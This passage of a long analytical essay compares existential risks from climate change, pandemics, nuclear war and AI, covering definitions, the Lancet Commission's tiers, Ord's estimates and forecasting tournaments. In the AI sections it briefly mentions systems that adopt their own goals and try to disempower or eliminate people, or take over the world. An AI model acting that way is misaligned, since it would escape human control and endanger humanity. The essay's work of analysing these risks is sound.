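Whatever the threshold, Baum argues that uncertainty makes a danger more likely to count as a global catastrophic risk. An event counts if there is any chance that its severity exceeds the threshold, and it is a nontrivial risk if that chance reaches some chosen minimum. For example, if the threshold is the death of 25 per cent of humanity, one danger might kill between 10 and 20 per cent and another between 0 and 30 per cent, with every figure in each range equally likely. Both would kill 15 per cent on average, but only the less certain one could pass the threshold, with a 1 in 6 chance.

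Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until research rules that out. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to study, but it is less successful at avoiding yes-or-no questions, because someone still has to choose both the threshold and the minimum chance.

### Existential for whom?

Much of the disagreement over whether climate change is existential disappears once people say whose existence they mean. In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) define an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. The threat must be to survival or to basic needs such as water, food and shelter. A loss of well-being usually isn't enough. By this definition, the 2021 floods in western Europe were existential for many people and some small communities, but not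 for Germany.

The definition is so broad that any deadly accident is existential for its victims. That does little harm if speakers always name the victims, but headlines and speeches often leave them out.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya distinguishes two senses of “existential” in MIT Climate Portal's *Why do some people call climate change an “existential threat”?*. In one, the worst warming threatens the survival of the human species. In the other, even much milder warming threatens particular cultures, languages and ways of life. His examples are the Inuit, whose culture depends on Arctic ice, and the people of low-lying islands, whose homelands the sea could cover. He expects ways of life that have lasted for centuries to start collapsing whether or not the planet gets hot enough to threaten everyone.

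People who disagree about whether climate change threatens the human species can still agree that it threatens the islands. The climate scientist Adam Schlosser, also quoted by MIT Climate Portal, ranks climate change far below nuclear war and pandemics as a risk to humanity's existence, but expects a "potentially existential disruption" to many people's way of life. *Climate Change Is—and Is Not—an Existential Risk*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes the same distinction but goes on to oppose fossil fuel bans and green subsidies.

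Even after we name an island state, it isn't obvious what its existence consists of. Its land could disappear while its people kept their language and government in another country. Or the land could stay above water but become too salty to farm, so everyone left and the community broke up. Kennedy Mbeva, a Cambridge researcher who also answered Gizmodo's question, notes that some Pacific islands are already negotiating migration to countries such as Australia. Under such an agreement, every islander could survive and still lose their way of life.

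### The International Court of Justice

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The opinion contains both of Setiya's senses of "existential" without clearly separating them. The court first reports that many participants described the dangers they faced, including for some a threat to "the very existence of their State". It then describes melting ice, floods, droughts, lost species and risks to human health, and concludes that these consequences "underscore the urgent and existential threat posed by climate change", without specifying for whom the threat is existential.

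Near the end, the court calls climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" that imperils all forms of life. This is closer to a claim about the whole species, but the judges give no probability of extinction and don't define "existential". IPS's headline, *Climate Change An Existential Threat To Humanity, Urges Action* (2025), added "to humanity", which is a reasonable guess at what the court meant but isn't in either passage.

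The word also had no part in the court's formal conclusions, in which it found that states have binding duties to protect the climate, including a duty to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm. A state can break that duty without endangering anyone's existence, so the opinion is poor evidence that the judges expected human extinction.

The court was more careful about whether a state continues to exist. Some participants had argued that a state should be presumed to continue even if it lost all its territory and its people had to leave. The court replied that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements "would not necessarily" end its statehood. An island country might therefore legally remain a state after the sea had covered it.

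### What the old question is good for

The argument for still asking whether a threat is existential is that, as Bostrom and Ord use the word, the question is whether the threat could cause a permanent loss. "Global catastrophic" also covers disasters from which the survivors would recover, so the term can hide this difference. Baum treats the two terms as interchangeable for the purposes of his 2024 paper.

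Kemp's definitions avoid part of this problem by giving extinction its own category, but they have no clear place for a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever. If it killed few people and kept industry running, it would cause neither extinction nor collapse and wouldn't come near the 25 per cent threshold. Beard and Kemp could say that self-government was at risk, since they allow for objects other than humanity and industrial society. They would then need to explain why losing it forever was worse than losing it for ten years, which would bring permanence back into the definition.

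Kemp and his colleagues might reply that permanence is a matter for ethics, which they want to separate from the study of risk. But the two can't be completely separated, because choosing to count deaths and damage to food systems, and not lost freedom, is also an ethical judgement.

There is also a practical argument for asking whether a threat is existential. R Street holds that a true existential threat to humanity, such as a civilisation-destroying asteroid heading for Earth, would justify almost any cost, while policies against other dangers should have benefits greater than their costs. On this view, governments need to know which kind of danger they face before they decide how much to spend.

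The asteroid is a misleading model, however, because its arrival is certain. A threat with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity wouldn't justify unlimited spending, and a threat that could never end humanity alone might still justify spending a great deal, as the warming example showed. Beard and Kemp add that drastic responses have their own dangers. For example, a government that fears small groups might obtain weapons of mass destruction could put everyone under constant surveillance. If people accept such measures because a threat is called "existential", that is a reason to use the label carefully.

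The two questions can also be combined, as in Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. A researcher can ask which outcomes would be beyond recovery, and then how much each driver adds to the chance of reaching them. The mistake Beard and Kemp identified was to stop after concluding that a threat is not existential by itself.

### Whether the word breeds despair

Some people object to calling climate change existential because they think it makes the public give up. Beard and Kemp believe this worry, the difficulty of the work and scientists' fear of seeming alarmist have all helped to discourage research on extreme warming. Kemp reports that fewer than 10 per cent of mentions of temperature rise in reports by the UN's climate science panel refer to 3°C or more, although over 60 per cent of the panel's authors surveyed in one study expected at least that much by 2100.

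The evidence on frightening messages is mixed. Beard and Kemp cite reviews that pooled many studies and were inconclusive about both fear and hope. They also cite a 2014 paper by Smith and Leiserowitz in which worry did better than hope, and hope did better than fear. Because Beard and Kemp see worry as a milder form of fear, they think a frightening message might still be useful once the first shock has faded.

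*Fear motivates and dread stalls* supports a similar distinction. Among the ten passing emotions measured, increasing fear and reducing dread were the most promising ways to raise support for climate policy. But neither emotion significantly predicted how people did on a task meant to stand in for climate action. The paper also describes a model in which a successful message must frighten people, show them the cause and then offer an easy way to remove the threat. Calling a threat "existential" does only the first, and it might produce dread instead of fear.

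A separate dispute is over how much attention the worst cases should get. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study societal collapse and extinction, but warn that exaggerating the likelihood of calamity has done harm. They think scientists and the public already give catastrophic scenarios more attention than Kemp and his colleagues admit. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintain that such risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. Both sides could be right about safety, because modelling a terrible outcome in a journal is very different from telling the public to expect it.

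Beard and Kemp's firmest answer is that researchers owe the public an honest assessment of the risks and clear advice on what to do, whatever mood this creates. The same standard applies to people who use "existential" to get attention. Schlosser understands why they do it, but he worries that the language is "a little distorted", and says it would be a tragedy if people acted on climate change only after someone had shown that it could wipe out humanity.

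## How likely each threat is to end humanity

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an international study, put the malicious use of AI in its top tier of threats, alongside nuclear war, because it judged that either could cause human extinction by 2100. It put climate change and natural pandemics in the tier below. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the medical journal *The Lancet* announced the Commission in 2022, with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, as its chairs.

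### How the Commission chose its 17 threats

The Commission examined hundreds of possible threats and looked for the largest causes of future health loss that policy could still reduce. For each one, it described a plausible best future and a plausible worst future between 2025 and 2100. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it then measured the gap between the two in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs. All 17 threats on the final list had a gap of at least 1 billion DALYs, twice the toll of COVID-19, so the list includes obesity, smoking and low educational attainment as well as nuclear war.

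Nobody can model human extinction from past cases, so for the top tier the Commission relied on expert opinion and on "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its estimates for AI came from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4 per cent and AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

For nuclear war, the main route to extinction is a famine that would reach countries far from the fighting. For AI, Common Dreams quotes several routes from the report, including the design of biological weapons, AI-controlled nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. Another is losing control of AI systems that adopt their own goals and try to disempower or eliminate people. This could happen without anyone intending harm, so "malicious AI" is too narrow a name for the category.

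The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because an impact or eruption this century is so unlikely. It also left out mirror life, cells made of mirror-image molecules that scientists have warned against building. According to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, it did so because nobody has made such cells yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. That is reasonable for a study that needs numbers, but it means a threat can be missing from the top tier because it is new.

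The list has no separate entry for engineered pathogens. It puts "naturally occurring pandemics" in the lower tier and includes AI-designed bioweapons under AI in the upper one, so a dangerous virus built in a laboratory without AI would fit neither entry.

The Commission's end date also affects where climate change ranks. The writer Julian Cribb paraphrases the Commission as not expecting warming to threaten human extinction before the twenty-second century, and for this reason he counts climate change as a third extinction threat (*Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, 2026). Suppose warming passes a point of no return in 2070 and the last people die in 2200. Ord would date the existential catastrophe to 2070, while a study that counts extinctions up to 2100 would leave it out. Climate change's lower tier is therefore a judgement about this century, and is weaker evidence about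 the eventual danger from this century's emissions.

### Why obesity scores higher than AI

The threats rank very differently on the Commission's main measure than they do by their chances of causing extinction. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives most of the figures in the table.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025 to 2100 (billion DALYs) | Extinction potential by 2100? |
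|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | No |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | No |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | No |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 | Yes |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | Yes |
| Climate change | 1.89 | No |

Natural pandemics are harder to rank. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes their figure as about the same as AI's, but it describes obesity's figure the same way, even though that figure is more than twice AI's.

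Obesity ranks first because it already harms an enormous number of people and will almost certainly continue to. The figures for AI and nuclear war also reflect their low probability, according to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026), so they are averages over many possible futures in which nothing happens and a few in which a great many people die.

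Such an average is sensitive to the estimated chance of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an extinction in the middle of the century killed 9 billion people who would each have had 50 more healthy years, a loss of 450 billion DALYs. With the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent chance, the expected loss is 1.8 billion DALYs, slightly less than the Commission's figure for climate change. With the specialists' 3 per cent, it is 13.5 billion, almost as much as income inequality. AI's place in the table could therefore depend on which group of forecasters one believes. On the same assumptions, a threat would need a more than 5 per cent chance of killing everyone to outscore obesity.

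That result will seem absurd to anyone who agrees with Parfit that the worst part of extinction is the loss of later generations. DALYs measure harm only to people who live during the period, so extinction counts only as a very large number of early deaths. If the future could contain 10^16 people, as Bostrom estimated, a 0.4 per cent chance of losing it would be an expected loss of 40 trillion lives, and the harm from obesity would be tiny by comparison.

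The Commission's measure suits its purpose, which was to find where health policy could save the most healthy years. The measure depends on how much people can change the outcome. A threat that was certain to kill a billion people whatever anyone did would score zero, because its best and worst futures would be identical.

Climate change has the lowest figure in the table partly because of what the Commission could measure. The 1.89 billion DALYs are the additional burden from warming of 4.4°C rather than about 1.8°C, mostly through direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution. Europa Press notes that the estimate excludes displacement, drought and effects on mental health, and that the losses would keep growing after 2100, so the figure is better read as a minimum. The Commission calculated each threat separately, and the same person can suffer from several of them, so the figures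 can't be added together to give a total.

The Commission's aim was to prompt action on all the threats, according to an editorial in *The Lancet* quoted by CNN, and it did not intend to rank them. But publishing a single number for each threat makes a ranking hard to avoid. The two tiers and the forecasts behind them are a better guide to what might end humanity.

### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

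The best-known estimates are still Ord's, from *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He put the total risk, including other threats, at about 1 in 6. These estimates were his own judgements after reviewing the evidence, and he warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

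By these estimates, AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to end humanity, and 1,000 times as likely as natural pandemics. If "pathogens" includes engineered ones, the risk from pathogens goes from far below that of climate change to far above it.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a larger group would agree on such numbers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They made forecasts, explained their reasons in writing, argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuading others.

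The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The medians for a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, were 20 and 9 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

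The superforecasters also ordered the threats differently from Ord.

| Threat | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 times |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 times |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 times |

Ord's figures should be higher than the superforecasters', since an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. That alone can't explain why he thought engineered pathogens were 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Both ranked AI first. The tournament included no separate question about extinction from climate change, so its results can't show where climate change ranks.

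"Extinction" in these forecasts also doesn't require everyone to die. In the Lancet Commission's account of nuclear war, as Cribb describes it, extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. A few thousand survivors might rebuild, so the probability forecasters gave to extinction may include futures in which humanity recovers.

The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict would avert 133 million deaths. The tournament's forecasts help to show how many of those deaths could come from extinction. The nuclear specialists gave extinction a 0.55 per cent chance, which is an expected toll of about 50 million in a world of 9 billion people. The superforecasters' 0.074 per cent would make it about 7 million. If the Commission used a probability close to either of these, most of the deaths in its estimate are from nuclear wars that leave many survivors, so even a threat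 in the top tier may do most of its expected harm without ending humanity.

### Why the two groups didn't converge

According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, the organisers hoped that months of argument would combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and lead both groups to converge on good predictions. The groups failed to do so, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

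Some of the reasons were practical. Participants who commented on the results recalled waiting more than a week for replies, trying to understand hastily written notes and losing interest. One reader of the report noted that 51 per cent of the specialists dropped out, and 19 per cent of the superforecasters did.

The sample may also have affected the result. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated extinction from AI as a priority. Specialists who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to spend months forecasting it. Superforecasters could have the opposite bias, because they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within about two years. Over such short periods, predicting no dramatic change is usually right.

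People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. They could have a good reason, such as a belief that governments handle every kind of crisis badly. But some people could also be more inclined to expect disaster, in which case both groups' forecasts about AI partly reflect the forecasters' temperament.

By 2025 some of the shorter-term predictions could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability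 of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

The data don't support trusting the specialists over the superforecasters on extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.6 million. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly.

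Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one of which was to predict that nothing would change. Applied to extinction, that rule would have been right every year so far and would be wrong only in the year humanity died out.

### Climate change: Halstead, Kemp and Baum

*Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report by the researcher John Halstead, gives the most detailed defence of the low estimates for climate change. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction from warming and struggled to get the total above 1 in 100,000, even counting every future century. That is a hundredth of Ord's figure, though Ord's also covered catastrophes that some people would survive.

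The argument for such a low number is that, to end humanity, warming would have to make food production fail almost everywhere, including in places that are now too cold to farm. Mammals survived periods in the distant past when the Earth was far hotter. People can also move, change crops and cool buildings, and the spread of cheap solar power has made the most extreme emissions less likely. Warming of 4°C would still be intolerable, but it is hard to describe how heat alone would kill the last few million people.

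*Climate Endgame*, which Kemp and his colleagues published the same year, argues that researchers have hardly studied the worst cases and that the danger comes mostly through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. It does not give a higher estimate of the risk. The paper estimates that about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and that about 2 billion could by 2070. Those places would include seven laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and parts of two nuclear-armed states.

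Halstead and Kemp can therefore both be largely right, because Halstead's 1 in 100,000 is for extinction caused directly by warming, while Kemp asks how far warming adds to other dangers. They disagree mainly about how far warming changes the chance of a nuclear war or a collapse from which nobody recovers. Neither has good evidence about that, because no modern society has faced 4°C of warming. *Climate Endgame* makes a strong case for more research, but a lack of research isn't evidence that the risk is high.

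Baum's point that uncertainty can raise a risk also applies to temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists expect 3°C of warming and that their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75°C. Then 6°C is four standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 32,000. If the best guess is still 3°C but the standard deviation is 1.5°C, then 6°C is only two standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 44. Doubling the uncertainty therefore makes warming above 6°C about 700 times as likely.

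This argument is a good reply to anyone who looks only at the most likely amount of warming. It is less useful for comparing the three threats, because it also applies to AI and engineered pathogens, about which we know even less. It also needs an estimate of what would happen at 6°C. If some people would almost certainly survive that much warming, a large increase in the chance of reaching it would barely raise the chance of extinction, though it would greatly raise the expected number of deaths.

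### Why natural outbreaks seldom threaten a whole species

A pathogen would have to kill virtually everyone to end humanity. A disease that killed 99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, far worse than any known pandemic, would leave 80 million alive. One that left 5,000 survivors would have killed all but 1 in 1.6 million.

Part of the reason lies in how epidemics end. Epidemiologists describe a disease by its basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. As more people recover or die, each new patient meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. Eventually each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies out before it has reached everyone. In the simplest model, the share of people who are ever infected, z, satisfies

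z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

In the model, about 80 per cent of people catch the disease if R₀ is 2. If R₀ is 5, about 99.3 per cent do, leaving about 56 million uninfected. If it is around 15, as for measles, only a few thousand people escape infection. But the model assumes that everybody mixes evenly and that nobody changes their behaviour, so it misses remote communities, closed borders and people who stay at home because their neighbours are dying. To end humanity, the disease would also have to kill practically everyone it infected, even though people's immune systems differ.

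Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which sets a rough upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural disease. The Global Priorities Project made this argument about natural catastrophes in general. If natural diseases had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about 1 in 500 million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per century, it would be about 14 per cent, and with Ord's 1 in 10,000, about 82 per cent. Our survival is therefore much easier to explain if the risk is very low.

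Some philosophers think this calculation proves less than it seems to, because only a species that survived could make it. It also draws almost entirely on centuries when people lived in small, scattered groups, without air travel or farms that hold thousands of animals. A new disease spreads faster today, although people now also have vaccines.

Neither argument is very reassuring about engineered pathogens. An attacker could release several diseases at once in many cities, so that people who survived one might die of another, and a long period without symptoms would delay precautions. These possibilities explain why Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. They don't show that anyone could carry out such an attack, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 per cent suggests that they doubted it. However, the tournament was in 2022, before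 AI models could design working viruses.

### AI: a range from almost nothing to near certainty

Estimates for AI are the highest and vary the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from well-known people in the field. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.9 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gives less than 0.01 per cent. Two other pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, give 20 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent. These figures are probabilities of "doom", which can mean extinction, a wider existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of power, so they are not all predictions of the same thing.

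A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers several versions of the question. For "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, and newspapers can accurately quote either figure. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 99 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 14.4 per cent.

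Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent among people who were asked nearly the same question before a talk at Harvard. People who attend a talk about extinction are likely to be worried already. The organisers had also changed the wording to ask about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years since the earlier survey.

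In 2026 some people who build AI systems gave much higher figures than the Lancet Commission's forecasters. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Anderson points out that this is over three times the specialists' figure for the whole century. The gap is even larger when the risks are compared per year. Spread evenly, a 3 per cent risk over 78 years is about 0.04 per cent a year, while a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, more than 25 times as much.

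Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure is conditional, someone who accepted it could still put the overall risk lower. If they thought such measures had an even chance of being adopted and would cut the risk to 10 per cent, their overall estimate would be 40 per cent.

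These people know the systems well, and they seem unlikely to be advertising their own industry by predicting that it may kill everyone. But they are only a few people, and their estimates made the news because they were alarming. Colleagues who would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent had less reason to post about it.

The stronger evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about what AI can do. The Olympiad result came years earlier than most of the tournament's forecasters expected. By October 2026 AI had gone well beyond competition problems, and *Le Monde* quoted a mathematician saying that OpenAI had "annihilated" their field of research. Anyone who gave a low estimate in 2022 because they expected slow progress should now raise it.

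Extinction from AI requires at least three things: people build systems powerful enough to cause it, they lose control of those systems or misuse them, and the result kills everyone. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave these steps chances of 50, 8 and 10 per cent, each given the steps before it. Multiplied together, they make the chance of extinction 0.4 per cent. If that person now regards powerful AI as certain, the total only doubles, to 0.8 per cent. To reach the specialists' 3 per cent, they would also have to think that loss of control or misuse is more likely, or that human survival is less likely.

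Rapid progress could also affect those later steps by leaving less time to develop safeguards, but it can't settle whether they will happen. A reader of the tournament report quotes its finding that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term indicators. Much of their disagreement was about how far to trust a detailed argument for an unprecedented event. A sceptic can accept every advance in mathematics and still doubt that a machine could hunt down the last survivors. A pessimist can reply that humans have driven many species to extinction without hunting down each animal, by using the land for something else.

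### What the numbers are good for

Estimates of the chance that humanity will end this century can't be tested the way rain forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. But there is only one twenty-first century. If humanity survives it, that outcome will be consistent with both a 0.4 per cent and a 50 per cent estimate of the risk, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be there to check.

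Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised them. They thought it would be smaller among specialists, who had usually considered the question before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand, more than the gap between the superforecasters and Irving.

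Agreement within a group also does not make its number reliable. The tournament report gives fairly narrow ranges around its medians, but these show only how much the median might have changed if the organisers had recruited different people of the same kind. Some readers took the narrow ranges as a sign of confidence, though a thousand forecasters who were all guessing could produce a very narrow range.

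The ranking of the threats is better supported than the probabilities. Ord and both groups in the tournament rated AI as more likely to end humanity than nuclear war, and the Lancet Commission put AI in a higher tier than climate change and natural pandemics. These judgements aren't independent, since the Commission used the tournament's forecasts and many of the specialists came from the same movement as Ord. But most of the superforecasters didn't, and they also ranked AI first, though their probability was 26 times lower than Ord's. The evidence is much weaker on whether engineered pathogens or nuclear war should come second.

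Some decisions don't require an exact probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction from AI means an expected 32 million deaths, and a 3 per cent chance means 240 million. Either would justify spending heavily on testing AI systems and on defences against engineered diseases. Whether to stop developing AI altogether is harder to decide, because stopping would also mean giving up medical and scientific advances. That decision could depend on whether the chance of extinction is 0.4 or 50 per cent.

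The extinction estimate matters less for climate change. The expected toll from extinction is 80,000 deaths at Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 and 8 million at Ord's 1 in 1,000. Most of the case for cutting emissions comes from harm short of extinction, including the 1.89 billion years of healthy life lost in the Commission's incomplete count, so a government can act without settling the argument between Halstead and Kemp.

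## Whether the nearest threat should come first

A government that thinks AI, disease and climate change all deserve action still has to decide which threat its next researcher should work on. One simple answer is to start with whichever could strike soonest. Imminence, meaning how soon people expect a threat to strike, is separate from its likelihood and severity, but it can matter a great deal because it affects who will have a chance to act.

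### Why nearness might matter

Only people who start work before 2035 can stop a threat that may strike that year, while a threat that may strike in 2095 can also be worked on by two more generations, who will probably be richer and know more about the danger. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, concludes that, all else being equal, people today should prefer to work on risks that might come early.

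An early catastrophe would also waste any preparations for a later one. This is a reason to put the nearest threat first, but its strength depends on how likely the early catastrophe is. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out in 2035, a plan to prevent a disaster in 2095 loses only 10 per cent of its expected value.

A year earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord had given a reason, which he called nearsightedness, to leave much of the direct work until later. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer might find that engineers have stopped building that kind, or that laws mattered more than research. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

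He still favoured starting early on work that is worth more the sooner people do it, such as finding out which risks matter most, training, and persuading others to join. He estimated that an hour spent recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, with each stage depending on the one before. In 2014 he advised spending the next decade mostly on building up people, money and knowledge, and concentrating on direct research after that.

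Nearsightedness is a reason to put imminent threats first as well as a reason to wait on distant ones, because people can aim their work better at a threat that is close. Ord added a note to his essay accepting Cotton-Barratt's point that some early direct research is a useful hedge in case a risk arrives sooner than expected.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios for the arrival of roughly human-level AI, one within 20 years of 2015 and the other 20 to 70 years after 2015. The model shows how preparing for the earlier arrival could be the better use of time, even though almost everyone at the time thought the later one much more likely.

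The argument starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard it is to make such AI safe. Suppose the problem is equally likely to need between 10 and 100 years of one researcher's work, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Going from 10 years of work to 100 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000. But the first step takes 90 years and the second takes 900, so each extra year in the first step adds ten times as much on average. In general, the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total amount of work people will have done by the time they need the answer.

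If AI comes soon, r will be smaller, because there will have been less time and probably fewer researchers. The value of extra work on S compared with L is therefore

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of a little extra work, p is the probability of each possibility, and n is how relevant today's work would be to it. Cotton-Barratt collected eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

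| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later: p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later: n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to soon: r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon: h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Extra work on the scenario in which AI comes soon was about three times as valuable, although the researchers thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely.

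This version assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that the amount of work grows exponentially because each researcher attracts more. Adding 1 per cent to all the work done so far then leaves the total 1 per cent larger at any later date, so the arrival date no longer matters. The size of the existing field does, because a newcomer adds a larger percentage to a smaller field. The ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S), where h is the work already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable.

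Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and took them only as weak support for more work on early AI. That caution seems right, because combining the lowest estimates in the first model makes later work about eight times as valuable as early work, while combining the highest makes early work about 150 times as valuable.

The inputs have also changed since 2015. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. On that estimate, such AI is more likely to arrive in the next 20 years than in the 50 years after that. Raising the first ratio from 0.22 to 1 and keeping the others fixed would make early work 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. But the others have probably changed too. Ord suspects that specialists in AI risk already plan heavily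 for an early arrival and may even be betting on it. If so, slower projects could now be the neglected ones.

In the first model, nearness raises a threat's priority mainly because it leaves other people less time to work on the problem. It therefore adds little priority if many people are already working on the threat. Suppose 10,000 people will work on a near threat for five years, and 100 people will work on a distant one for 40 years. The near threat will get 50,000 years of work and the distant one 4,000, so if the threats are otherwise alike, an extra year of work does 12.5 times as much good on the distant one.

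The model also fits some threats better than others. Cotton-Barratt recommends it for problems whose difficulty is unknown, and says that people who know more about the difficulty should model it directly. That second piece of advice applies to much of climate change, where the main remedy is known and a government can estimate the cost of replacing a coal power station.

### Hinton's comparison

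The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known comparison between two of the Big Three in May 2023, shortly after leaving Google's parent company. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) reports him saying that he didn't want to devalue climate change, which he called "a huge risk too", but that AI might end up being more urgent.

He based the comparison on remedies, though he also said the danger from AI was close enough to justify working very hard on it straight away. He said it's easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because if people stop burning carbon, things will eventually be all right, whereas it wasn't at all clear what anyone should do about AI. He repeated the contrast in a 2024 interview for the Nobel Prize website, adding that the obstacles on climate were a lack of political will and large companies unwilling to give up their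 profits.

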